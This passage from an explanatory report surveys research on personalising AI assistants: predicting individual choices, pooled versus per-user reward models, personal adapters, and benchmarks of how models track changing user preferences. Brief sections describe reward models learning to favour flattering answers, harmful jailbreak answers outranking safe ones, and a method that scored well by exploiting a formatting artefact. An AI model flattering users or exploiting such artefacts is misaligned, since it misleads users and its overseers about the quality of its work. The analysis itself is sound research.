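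The questions may explain the difference between the two studies. Qwen could learn how other people with similar interviews had answered the test questions, while the Columbia researchers tested their model on questions absent from its training. Even in the interview study, the fine-tuned model still predicted the same answer for nearly everyone in economic games.

Much larger training datasets exist, but success with them doesn't necessarily mean better predictions for individuals. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people. The main test measured how well the model predicted the distribution of answers in a group.

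These experiments trained a shared model on how personal information relates to answers, then put one person's information in its context. None of them trained a separate adapter for each person, so they can't show whether training on Ines's own answers would add anything.

### Learning from choices instead of descriptions

Questionnaires record what people say about themselves or expect to do. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of what people did with their money on Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade contracts whose value depends on whether an event happens. Each account, or wallet, has a public trading history but no name attached.

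The models had to predict which side of a question a wallet would finally hold, which the researchers treat as the owner's revealed belief. They also had to predict whether the wallet's next trade would be to buy or sell. Without any history, the baseline was right about 53% of the time on both tasks.

A written summary of the wallet's past behaviour worked best for predicting the trader's beliefs. GPT-5.4 was 73.2% accurate with the summary, compared with 70.8% with the recent trading record. The trading record was better for predicting the next trade, at 75.4% against 69.1% for the summary. Most of the 11 models showed the same pattern. A summary might include the trader's usual doubts about optimistic forecasts but omit a purchase made that morning that explains the next sale.

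Much of these gains may come from learning how traders in general behave rather than from individual habits, since GPT-5.4 also reached 71.0% on beliefs when it received evidence retrieved from other wallets. Some may also come from the direct record showing what a wallet already holds, which limits what its owner can sell.

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with their descriptions of what they wanted. For five weeks, 19 computer scientists used an AI system that writes reports on research papers. Before writing each report, the system proposed actions such as adding a section on datasets, and the users selected the ones they wanted. In total, they made 8,103 decisions to select or reject an action.

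The researchers then asked GPT-5 to predict later decisions from different kinds of information, without changing its weights. They scored it by macro-F1, which gives equal importance to predicting selections and rejections.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 0.497 |
| How often the user selects actions | 0.592 |
| Five rules the user wrote | 0.603 |
| A sample of decisions from all users | 0.614 |
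| Five rules a model inferred from the user's decisions | 0.631 |
| Fifty of the user's past decisions | 0.641 |
| All the user's past decisions | 0.683 |

Users' past decisions were the best guide to their later ones. The rules users wrote themselves did no better than a sample of decisions from everybody. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, since five sentences contain much less information than roughly 300 decisions. Rules that a model inferred were just as short and scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

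More personal information did not always help. Adding papers that reflected the user's interests to the full record of decisions lowered the score from 0.683 to 0.582. The papers described what the users worked on, which was a poor guide to what they wanted in a particular report.

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether the record could improve the system's suggestions. Eighteen of the users asked new questions and chose from actions that GPT-4.1 had generated. They selected 86% of the actions based on their past decisions, compared with 82% of those based on the question alone and 74% of those based on their own written rules. The test did not measure whether the resulting reports were more useful.

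Five months after the first study, 18 users repeated some of their decisions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.672, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.664 on the same questions. GPT-5 still had room to improve on the two most consistent users, whose new choices scored 0.945 and 0.823, higher than GPT-5 scored for them. For the less consistent users, GPT-5 predicted the old choices better than the new choices did.

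Some of the changes had clear reasons. One user first asked for a report to begin with definitions because they would suit its audience. Five months later, the same user rejected the definitions as unnecessary for someone who already knew the subject. An assistant can't learn from past decisions who will read the next report, so it may need to ask.

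## Why a model trained on many people's ratings suits individuals poorly

Balepur and colleagues kept each user's decisions separate to predict what that user would want. Companies that train assistants on people's choices usually combine them. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that most reward models learn a single idea of a good answer from everyone's pooled choices. Where people disagree, the model learns a compromise, and the assistant applies it to everybody.

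### How a model learns from pairs of answers

A company shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It trains a reward model on many of these choices, then uses the model's scores as rewards when training the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The reward model gives each answer a score, u. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer a to answer b:

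P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when the first response leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

The reward model's score depends on the request and the answer, but not on who will read the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A reward model trained on both people's choices gives the two answers about the same score, so the scores don't help decide which user should get which answer.

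### A hidden vote

In training data of this kind, the rater's identity is "hidden context", which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. They proved that, when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each alternative.

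Suppose an assistant can write short (S), medium (M) or long (L) replies. Forty percent of its users rank them S, M, L, another 40% rank them L, M, S, and the remaining 20% rank them M, S, L.

| Reply | Share preferring it to S | Share preferring it to M | Share preferring it to L | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 40% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Medium | 60% | – | 60% | 1.2 |
| Long | 40% | 40% | – | 0.8 |

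Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares gives the same order, with scores of about 0.27 for medium-length replies, 0 for short ones and −0.27 for long ones. An assistant trained to maximise the score will therefore send everyone medium-length replies, although only 20% of users rank them first.

Medium is a sensible choice if everyone has to receive the same length, because it is nobody's last choice and would beat either alternative in a two-way vote. But 80% of users then get their second choice, even though the assistant could have given each of them their first.

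*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can also fail to pick an option that would beat every other one in a two-way vote. If 60% of users rank replies short, medium, long and 40% rank them medium, long, short, a majority prefers short replies to either alternative, but medium wins with a score of 1.4 to short's 1.2. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer long replies to medium ones, medium would fall to 0.8 and short would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences for this reason.

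Choices between pairs also don't show how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose that 80% of the users are wealthy, and that the information is worth 10 points to each poorer student and minus 1 point to each wealthy student, who finds it annoying. Including it would benefit students by 1.2 points on average, but answers that included it would lose 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone.

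The Borda result assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. A request can also reveal some of the hidden context. If Ines asks for a two-line reply, even a pooled model can learn that a short reply is better.

### Reward models that take the user's history

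One remedy is to make the score depend on the user's earlier choices as well as on the answer. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model of this type from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model takes a sample of the user's past choices, generates a description of what the user seems to want in the current situation, and turns this into weighted criteria for scoring the answers. The criteria can change with the situation, since someone may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in a relaxed chat.

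A few past choices can be misleading, so the system writes several sets of criteria, averages the resulting scores, and combines them with scores based on the histories of similar users. The model improved on earlier results by an average of 2.31%, and the averaging added about 3%.

The main difficulty is getting enough data about each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) simulated limited feedback by training on 100 or 150 comparisons from each existing user and 50 from each new one. Even 50 is a lot to ask of someone who has just installed an assistant. Existing records may be able to replace these comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranking model that used only a written profile of each user, with no labelled comparisons. On three datasets, it matched the best personalised reward models that needed them.

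Adding a term for the individual user to a reward model doesn't guarantee an improvement, even with hundreds of comparisons. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a reward model whose score is the sum of a shared part and a personal correction. They could measure how much the corrections contributed by setting them to zero.

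One study adapted a general reward model by adding a part shared by all users and a personal correction for each one. It was trained on choices by 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The adapted model predicted about 67% of new choices correctly, 3 percentage points more than the general model. Removing the personal corrections changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared part. For new users, a correction learned from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The corrections were no more useful on a second dataset of 1,029 people, who had made far fewer choices each.

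The method can detect strong differences between people. When Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with conflicting tastes, scoring each user's choices with that user's own preferences was 91% accurate, compared with 52% for a single shared set. They caution that real preferences could be weaker or take a form that their model can't represent. Alternatively, the real raters may have agreed about most of what makes an answer good. If so, pooling their ratings did them little harm, whereas the example with three lengths of reply assumes that people disagree sharply.

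The same researchers found that an earlier method, LoRe, had appeared to work so well because of a formatting error. Its software stored the answers people chose as ordinary text but stored the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could pick the right answer just by avoiding the brackets. Correcting the error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model.

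### How well general quality predicts personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed so that the right answer depends on the user. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, however, the answers that covered the points averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and those that avoided them about 1.5.

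A reward model passes an item if it gives the first answer the higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, got fewer than 76% of items right in every subject area.

| Subject area | Gemini 3 Flash, question and answers only | Gemini 3 Flash, with the user's profile and criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 72.4% | 97.8% |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 75.9% | 99.1% |
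| Society and culture | 75.5% | 98.6% |

The models received no information about the user in the main test, so the scores below 76% show how well a general idea of quality predicts personal preferences, not how well the models personalise when they have such information. The general idea predicts preferences fairly well because people's wishes overlap. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on how to talk to a supervisor, which many other people would also have found useful.

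Some of the success may have been unrelated to personal preferences. The rejected answers scored between 4.3 and 4.7 for general quality, slightly below the chosen ones at about 4.9 to 5.0. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage in judging answers it had written.

General reward models benefited from a user's history only when another model first used it to infer the user's likely criteria. They became less accurate when Ma and colleagues added ten relevant items from the history to their input. These items were past questions, which show what interests someone but not necessarily what they want from an answer. Balepur and colleagues had found a similar drop when they gave GPT-5 papers that matched a user's interests. Given the inferred criteria, the reward models regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it.

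A high score on this test doesn't guarantee better answers in practice. Ma and colleagues had each of six reward models choose the best of 16 answers to every question, then measured how well the chosen answers met the users' criteria. The model with the lowest test score chose the second-best answers by this measure. The correlation between the two rankings of the six models was only 0.26, although it was even lower for two older tests.

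### A separate adapter for each user

Another remedy is to train the assistant itself on each user's records and store the result in a personal adapter. For a table of weights with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, the two thin tables of a LoRA adapter hold r(d₁ + d₂) numbers, where r is the inner dimension. The size of the whole adapter is the sum over all the tables it adjusts:

numbers per user = Σ r(d₁ + d₂)

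The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 32 layers. Adapting two 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices in each layer with a LoRA adapter of rank r = 8 takes 64 × 8 × 8,192, or about 4.19 million numbers. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports the same size for the personal adapters tested. At two bytes per number, one adapter takes 8.4 megabytes. Adapters for 1,024 users take 8.6 gigabytes, and those for a million users would take 8.4 terabytes.

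Storing that much on disk is affordable, but running the adapters is harder. A graphics card works most efficiently when it applies the same weights to many users' requests at once. With personal adapters, each request also needs its own small calculation, and the card has to hold or fetch the right adapter. *LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM, a common program for running language models, could handle fewer requests as the number of different adapters they used increased.

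Giving each user a separate adapter can also take a lot of space. In the tests described in *Scute* (2026), a LoRA adapter of rank 64 took 0.34 gigabytes, so a thousand of them would need about 340 gigabytes. The paper's system uses other kinds of adapter that take only a few megabytes each. With these, a single graphics card could serve 1,024 users and handle requests at 1.5 times the rate it could sustain with equivalent LoRA adapters.

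#### Adapters against retrieval

Whether personal adapters are worth training depends largely on how much data each person has. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested them against retrieval on seven tasks. On average, retrieval improved on an unpersonalised model by 14.9%, personal adapters by 1.1%, and the two together by 16.0%. The adapters helped more when people had longer histories. They helped most with writing subject lines for private emails, which the model is unlikely to have seen in its original training.

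Sui and colleagues got a different result. They took a model already trained on each task with other people's records and added either retrieval or a personal adapter. They also tested their own method, LINEUP. In the table, ROUGE-1 measures how many words a model's text shares with what the person wrote.

| Task | Task training only | With retrieval | With a personal adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
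| Film tags (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Titles of research papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Rewritten tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

Personal adapters beat retrieval on five of the six tasks, though only barely on tweets. The choice of users probably explains much of the contrast with Salemi and Zamani. Sui and colleagues followed the procedure of *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), which tested its adapters on the 100 people with the longest histories. The two comparisons also used different models, so they don't show how long a history has to be before an adapter outperforms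 retrieval.

Personal training achieves almost nothing when each person's history is very short. Researchers at Google tested it with eight examples per person (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*). A small model writing product reviews in each person's style scored 33.06 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 with one adapter shared by everyone, and 33.27 after further training on each person's eight examples.

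Augenstein and colleagues did better with a hypernetwork, a second network that produces adapters. After being trained on thousands of other people's reviews, it could immediately generate an adapter for someone from eight of their examples. These adapters scored 34.08, but only 31.93 when the examples came from the wrong person. The method needs far less computation on the user's phone than training does, but it relies on new users resembling the people whose reviews it was trained on. The researchers expect it to serve unusual people poorly and think that only training on those people's own data would help them much.

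LINEUP also relies on what people have in common. Sui and colleagues found that personal adapters trained separately for different users had learned much of the same thing. A set of 32 patterns taken from some users' adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters (measured by their squared size), compared with 0.8% for random patterns. LINEUP therefore stores a library of shared components, chooses among them using the person's history and current request, and keeps only eight trained numbers for each user. For 1,024 users, it needs 151 megabytes, nearly all of it for the shared components. It also gave the best results on all six tasks, so storing more numbers for each user did not capture more about them.

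None of these scores measures whether the text is true. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) reports that personal adapters reproduce a user's style but confidently make up facts missing from the user's records. An adapter also goes out of date as its user changes, unless someone retrains it.

### The case for pooled training

Some standards should be the same for everyone. The deadline for Ines's tax return and the safety of mixing two cleaning products don't depend on what she wants. Raters make mistakes about such things, but when a company pools many people's choices, their different mistakes tend to cancel out, which can't happen when the ratings come from one person.

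Pooling can also protect people from flattery. Suppose Ines approves answers that call her prices fair and rejects those that say she charges too little. A reward model trained only on her choices would learn to favour the answers that call her prices fair, and the better it fitted her, the more reliably it would do so. Other raters have no stake in what she charges, so their choices would shift a pooled model towards the more useful answer. But if raters in general prefer answers that agree with them, pooled training will reward agreement too.

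Simply averaging people's ratings is not enough to make a model safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time. Adding the harmlessness choices reduced this to 25%. Training on the harmlessness choices alone reduced it to 4%, but that model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

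One user's clicks would probably resemble the helpfulness choices, since people rarely reward an assistant for refusing them. Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness choices helped, but a quarter of the harmful answers still ranked ahead because great helpfulness could outweigh the harm. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer did better. The range is wide when the two standards conflict, and ranking answers by the bottom of it cut the share of harmful answers that ranked ahead to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

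A personal assistant could likewise first use shared standards to rule out false or dangerous answers, then use Ines's history to choose among the rest. It would keep its replies short because she prefers them that way, but it would still tell her if her prices didn't cover her costs, even though she dislikes bad news. Shared standards and personal preferences can't always be separated, because a reply as short as she likes may have no room for a warning she needs.

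## Whether assistants keep up with a user over six months of conversation

A personal history can mislead an assistant once the person has changed. For example, Ines might ask for long explanations while learning her accounting software and no longer want them six months later, but an assistant relying on her history could keep giving them. *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026; revised 19 November 2026) tests whether language models can keep up with such changes.

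One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers her questions with more questions. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer clear, direct frameworks for thinking through decisions, but she never tells the assistant. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that looks up her stated preference will reply with more questions, because it recalls what she said but has not inferred that her preference changed.

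### How the test works

Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash) each wrote six months of synthetic conversations for 120 users, or 360 users in all. The average history contains about 4,300 messages and 163,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 400-page book.

A program tracked each user's circumstances and preferences, and how the preferences depended on one another. A change of diet, for example, could affect a user's choice of restaurants and then their plans with friends. The program also recorded which life event caused each change. Li and colleagues therefore know when and why every preference changed, which nobody can know for certain about a real person.

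Each question stops a conversation partway, and the model must choose which of five replies best suits the user. One published example concerns a restaurant owner in Philadelphia who, after a breakup in September, liked the assistant to comfort her with stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant had a fire, she won an award, and she announced a run for city council. By December, she preferred step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asked for a boost of confidence. The five replies are a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, some quick tips and a few words of sympathy. All would suit a nervous speaker, but only the plan counts as correct. The story is included to detect models that rely on her old preference.

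Of the 4,245 questions, 59% concern preferences that changed and the rest concern preferences that stayed the same.

### Why some models scored below chance

The researchers gave 25 models the full history with each question. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | All questions | Unchanged preferences | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the best) | 52.8% | 54.8% | 51.3% |
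| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3% | 27.9% | 25.1% |

Ten of the 25 models, including GPT-5, scored below 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. Scores this low are possible because of how the researchers chose the questions. They showed 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the user's full history and kept only those that all five got wrong, so that nobody could answer correctly just by picking the most appealing reply. If the five models had guessed independently and at random, about a third of the candidates would have remained (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Only 9.4% did, which suggests that the correct reply often stood out.

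In the questions that remain after filtering, the reply that looks best without the user's history is usually wrong. For example, if most models would offer sympathy to a nervous speaker, the filter drops the questions where sympathy is correct and keeps the others. A model that makes little use of the history will keep choosing sympathy and score below 20%, even on preferences that never changed.

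The scores depend heavily on the filter. When the researchers required only three of the five models to fail, the questions were easier, and the average score was 38.9%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 73.7%.

A filter like this can also keep faulty questions. If the reply marked as correct doesn't express the intended preference, all five models will probably reject it, and the question will stay in the test. In an earlier version of the paper, the reply marked as correct for the restaurant owner compared her to the Liberty Bell and gave her a mantra, but contained no plan. The researchers later had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read replies individually and name the preference each expressed. Both gave the intended answer for about 82% of the replies, so even an excellent model might score well below 100% on the test.

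### How often models chose the outdated reply

All 25 models chose the outdated reply in more than 25% of their errors, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The average was 29.2% and the maximum was 37.8%. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that models keep relying on outdated preferences, but their first result comes mostly from the conversations that o3 wrote. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of errors on questions from those conversations, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which make up 77% of the test. Those two shares are about the same as for any other wrong reply. The accuracy gap is better evidence, because it was between 2.5 and 2.9 points on all three sets of questions. It is still small compared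 with the overall error rate. Models averaged only 27.9% accuracy on preferences that had never changed, so most of their errors had another cause.

Shortening the histories helped only with unchanged preferences. In one version, each question came within two weeks of the last mention of the preference, and the histories averaged about 95,000 tokens. Average accuracy on unchanged preferences was 31.4%, compared with 28.9% on the o3 comparison questions. On changed preferences, it was about 26% in both cases. Rewriting o3's conversations so that users stated their preferences outright also helped little, raising average accuracy from 27.0% to 27.9%.

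### Giving models only the relevant conversations

A model might fail because it misses the life event among thousands of messages, or because it finds the event but doesn't infer what follows from it. To tell these apart, the researchers took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut the histories down to the conversations in which the user had expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones in which the user had expressed the new preference. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user says that the preference has changed and what it is now.

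| What the model received | Typical length | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 tokens | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 tokens | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 5,300 tokens | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant material did not improve either model's score, so finding the event was not the main problem. Adding the sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Astra's gain clearly came from what the sentence said, since an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox made no difference. The evidence is weaker for Argon. The irrelevant sentence raised its score by 4.6 points, and a paraphrase of the real one raised it by 6.7, which could be due to chance.

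Astra was still wrong half the time after the user stated the new preference. Astra may have failed to apply it, or the correct reply may not have expressed the preference clearly.

People found the inference fairly easy. Three annotators read what the user had said about the life event and picked the user's new preference from five options. The majority picked the intended one for 87% of 60 questions. But their task was easier than the models' task, because they knew which preference was in question and chose between short descriptions instead of complete replies.

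The models did better when the user had also expressed the new preference after the event. Given only the relevant conversations, Astra scored 35.2% on those questions and 20.2% on questions where the event was the only clue. Argon scored 65.9% and 51.4%. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why a behavioural history could help. For example, if Ines hires an office manager, an assistant can only guess that she now wants shorter summaries of her suppliers' emails, but it has some evidence once she starts closing the long summaries unread.

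### Why a search misses the evidence

Li and colleagues also tried retrieval, replacing the full history with ten messages from it. They tested a search that matches words, two that compare embeddings, and a rule that takes the ten latest messages. Every method lowered the accuracy of all five models. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%.

The word-matching search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. For example, when a user who has become chief executive asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, her question resembles her old philosophical discussions more than the news of her appointment. Search also can't find a statement of her new preference if she never made one.

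Allowing more than ten messages out of over 4,000 would include the event more often, but the 200-question test suggests that this alone wouldn't solve the problem. Taking notes didn't solve it either. Astra and Argon each wrote up to 400 words of notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that had changed. When answering from their notes, Astra scored 21.5% and Argon 42.0%, both lower than when they read the conversations themselves.

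Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) found in *LUCid* that search can fail even when nothing about the user has changed. Their 1,936 questions depend on facts that users revealed while discussing something else. For example, a good workout routine depends on the user's age, but the only clue to it may be in a conversation about an unrelated subject. The longest histories contain 500 conversations, or about 620,000 tokens.

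Earlier tests made retrieval look better than it is. In three of the four that the researchers examined, the relevant conversation was more similar to the question than a randomly chosen one in 91% to 99% of cases. In the hardest part of the researchers' own test, with 200 conversations per user, ordinary retrieval placed the relevant conversation among its top five results only 0.7% of the time, and the best system did so 3.2% of the time. The researchers chose relevant conversations that were unlike the question and irrelevant ones that resembled it, so these figures show how badly search can fail but not how often real users would run into the problem.

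They also gave four models shorter histories of 50 conversations without using any search:

| What the model received | Answers that suited the user |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 43–47% |
| Everything the user had said | 49–57% |
| The relevant conversations only | 71–80% |
| The fact itself, stated outright | 95–96% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations helped a great deal here, unlike in the 200-question test, perhaps because a conversation can reveal a user's age or religion fairly directly, while a new job only makes a change of taste more likely.

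### Hints in conversations and app logs

People often reveal their preferences to an assistant unintentionally. For example, an email they want help wording may mention that they don't eat meat. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such hints, using 1,000 simulated users and questions with four possible answers. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. Cutting the histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference.

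The models relied partly on stereotypes. They were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted the stereotype of someone with the user's background, and 33.0% of the time when it contradicted the stereotype. They were also poor at telling the user's preferences from other people's, and answered 17.5% of those questions correctly. An assistant with this weakness might read a supplier's email asking to settle things by phone and conclude that Ines likes phone calls.

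Jiang and colleagues improved the results by using reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 4 billion weights, on 18,000 questions about other simulated users. It scored 53.8%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5. A version that learned to keep notes of at most 2,000 tokens, and answered only from them, scored 55.2%. Astra and Argon had no such training, which may be why their notes made their answers worse. However, the same process produced the training and test questions, so the small model may have learned something about how the questions were written as well as how to understand users.

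Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, tested models on app logs, which are closer to a behavioural history than conversations are. They created 12 weeks of activity for each of 150 synthetic users, using anonymised logs from a commercial platform as a guide. The 143,008 records cover clothing, food, housing and travel. Another model scored the answers to 300 requests, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how fully and how deeply they drew on the user's records.

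The best of 19 models averaged 3.90 with the complete logs. With only the relevant records, the best score was 4.07. Requests often required combining records from different parts of a user's life, and on these Kimi K2.6's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11 when it was given records from only one part. All 19 models scored higher with retrieved original records than with stored notes about them, by an average of 0.21 points. The stronger models scored higher still with the complete log.

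Models that personalised more also tended to protect privacy less, for instance by quoting the exact time and place of something the user had done. Kimi K2.6 was an exception, with one of the highest personalisation scores as well as good privacy protection. A language model scored privacy by judging whether an answer would make the user uncomfortable, which is different from asking users whether they want remembered details in their answers.

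### Results for newer models

The strongest of the 25 models in the full HorizonBench test dates from 2025, and the researchers tried Astra and Argon on only a small part of it. Argon scored 63.5% on 200 questions, which suggests that newer models may do considerably better, although Claude Opus 4.5's 52.8% came from a different set of questions. *CAPTURE* (2026) has since used the same simulated users to evaluate other systems. A method that retrieves recent messages scored 0.79 for revising beliefs about the user, but the study used its own measures, so this score is not comparable with the HorizonBench percentages.

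Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes Memora, which tests memory over weeks and months as users revise and contradict what they said earlier. The strongest systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 when they had to remember information over three months. The main tests used models from 2025, and Genies spot-checked newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Repeated choices are hard to interpret too. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asks 3,328 questions about 114 synthetic users whose habits show only in what they choose. A habit may apply only in some situations, and a history may contain suggestions from the assistant that the user never accepted. The best memory system answered 33.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Giving the model a compressed version of the whole history worked better, at 42.0%. Human reviewers who saw only the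 relevant evidence agreed with each other on 93% to 100% of the answers, so the questions were not too ambiguous to answer. The researchers tested two mid-sized or low-cost models, Qwen3-235B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and stronger ones might do better.

### Whether a real user would have changed

All these users are simulated, and their preferences may not change in the same way as real people's. To make their simulation more realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described an event they expected in the next two weeks, chose six preferences that seemed relevant to it, and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers then looked at 470 events that had started by the next survey. They counted an event as changing a person's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, and 17.5% of events met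 that definition.

The figure depends heavily on the definition. It would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points instead of three, and 6.6% with a threshold of four. The calculation also doesn't correct for people's inconsistency, which would have moved some ratings without any event. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so other people's preferences may change more or less often.

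The survey also can't confirm the test's answers, because it measures only how often preferences change. A language model decided which new preference would follow from each event in the simulation. The annotators' choices show that people found these changes plausible, but an individual may react differently. A new chief executive, for example, might value Socratic discussion more than ever because nobody at work questions her any longer. A model can therefore do well on the test by knowing how people typically react to an event, without learning how the particular user reacts.

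Assistants also often miss changes that leave less room for doubt than a shift in taste. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions having broken a leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting the bicycle, whatever the user's tastes. The test contains 400 such cases, each with three questions. In this example, the first asks directly whether the user still cycles, the second wrongly assumes so by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike, and the third asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model was right 55.2% of the time, and models often accepted the false assumption. They wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so the difficulty is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

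A real assistant can ask the user when it is unsure of an inference, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow. If it asked the new chief executive, the answer would give it the kind of information that raised Astra's score by 22 points.

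## Whether people prefer answers that draw on their own history

An assistant can know a user's preferences and still give worse answers by applying them. Most of the tests described so far check whether a model found or inferred the right preference, not whether the user wanted it used. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study published in October 2026 by researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities, 87 users judged this directly by comparing pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on their memories.

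### How the researchers made the pairs

Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to generate a list of recent questions and a description of themselves in 16 to 30 single sentences. ChatGPT was to base the description on past conversations and the notes it had saved from them. Participants could edit the result. They then typed or dictated events from the past month, aiming for 30.

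For each question, an embedding search picked nine of these memories. The researchers chose GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 at random to write two answers, one with the nine memories in its context and one without. They also varied the instructions. Under cautious instructions, the model could use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. Under ordinary ones, it was supposed to work in relevant memories naturally, and under aggressive ones, it was supposed to look for connections to the user's life and mention them explicitly.

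Another language model then selected 15 pairs per person from a pool of 100, favouring those in which the memories had changed the answer most. Participants knew that the answers differed in their use of memory, but the labels did not show which was which. They chose the answer they would rather receive. After removing careless and incomplete responses, the researchers had 821 judgements left.

| Instructions and model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
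|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, all models | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, all models | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive, all models | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
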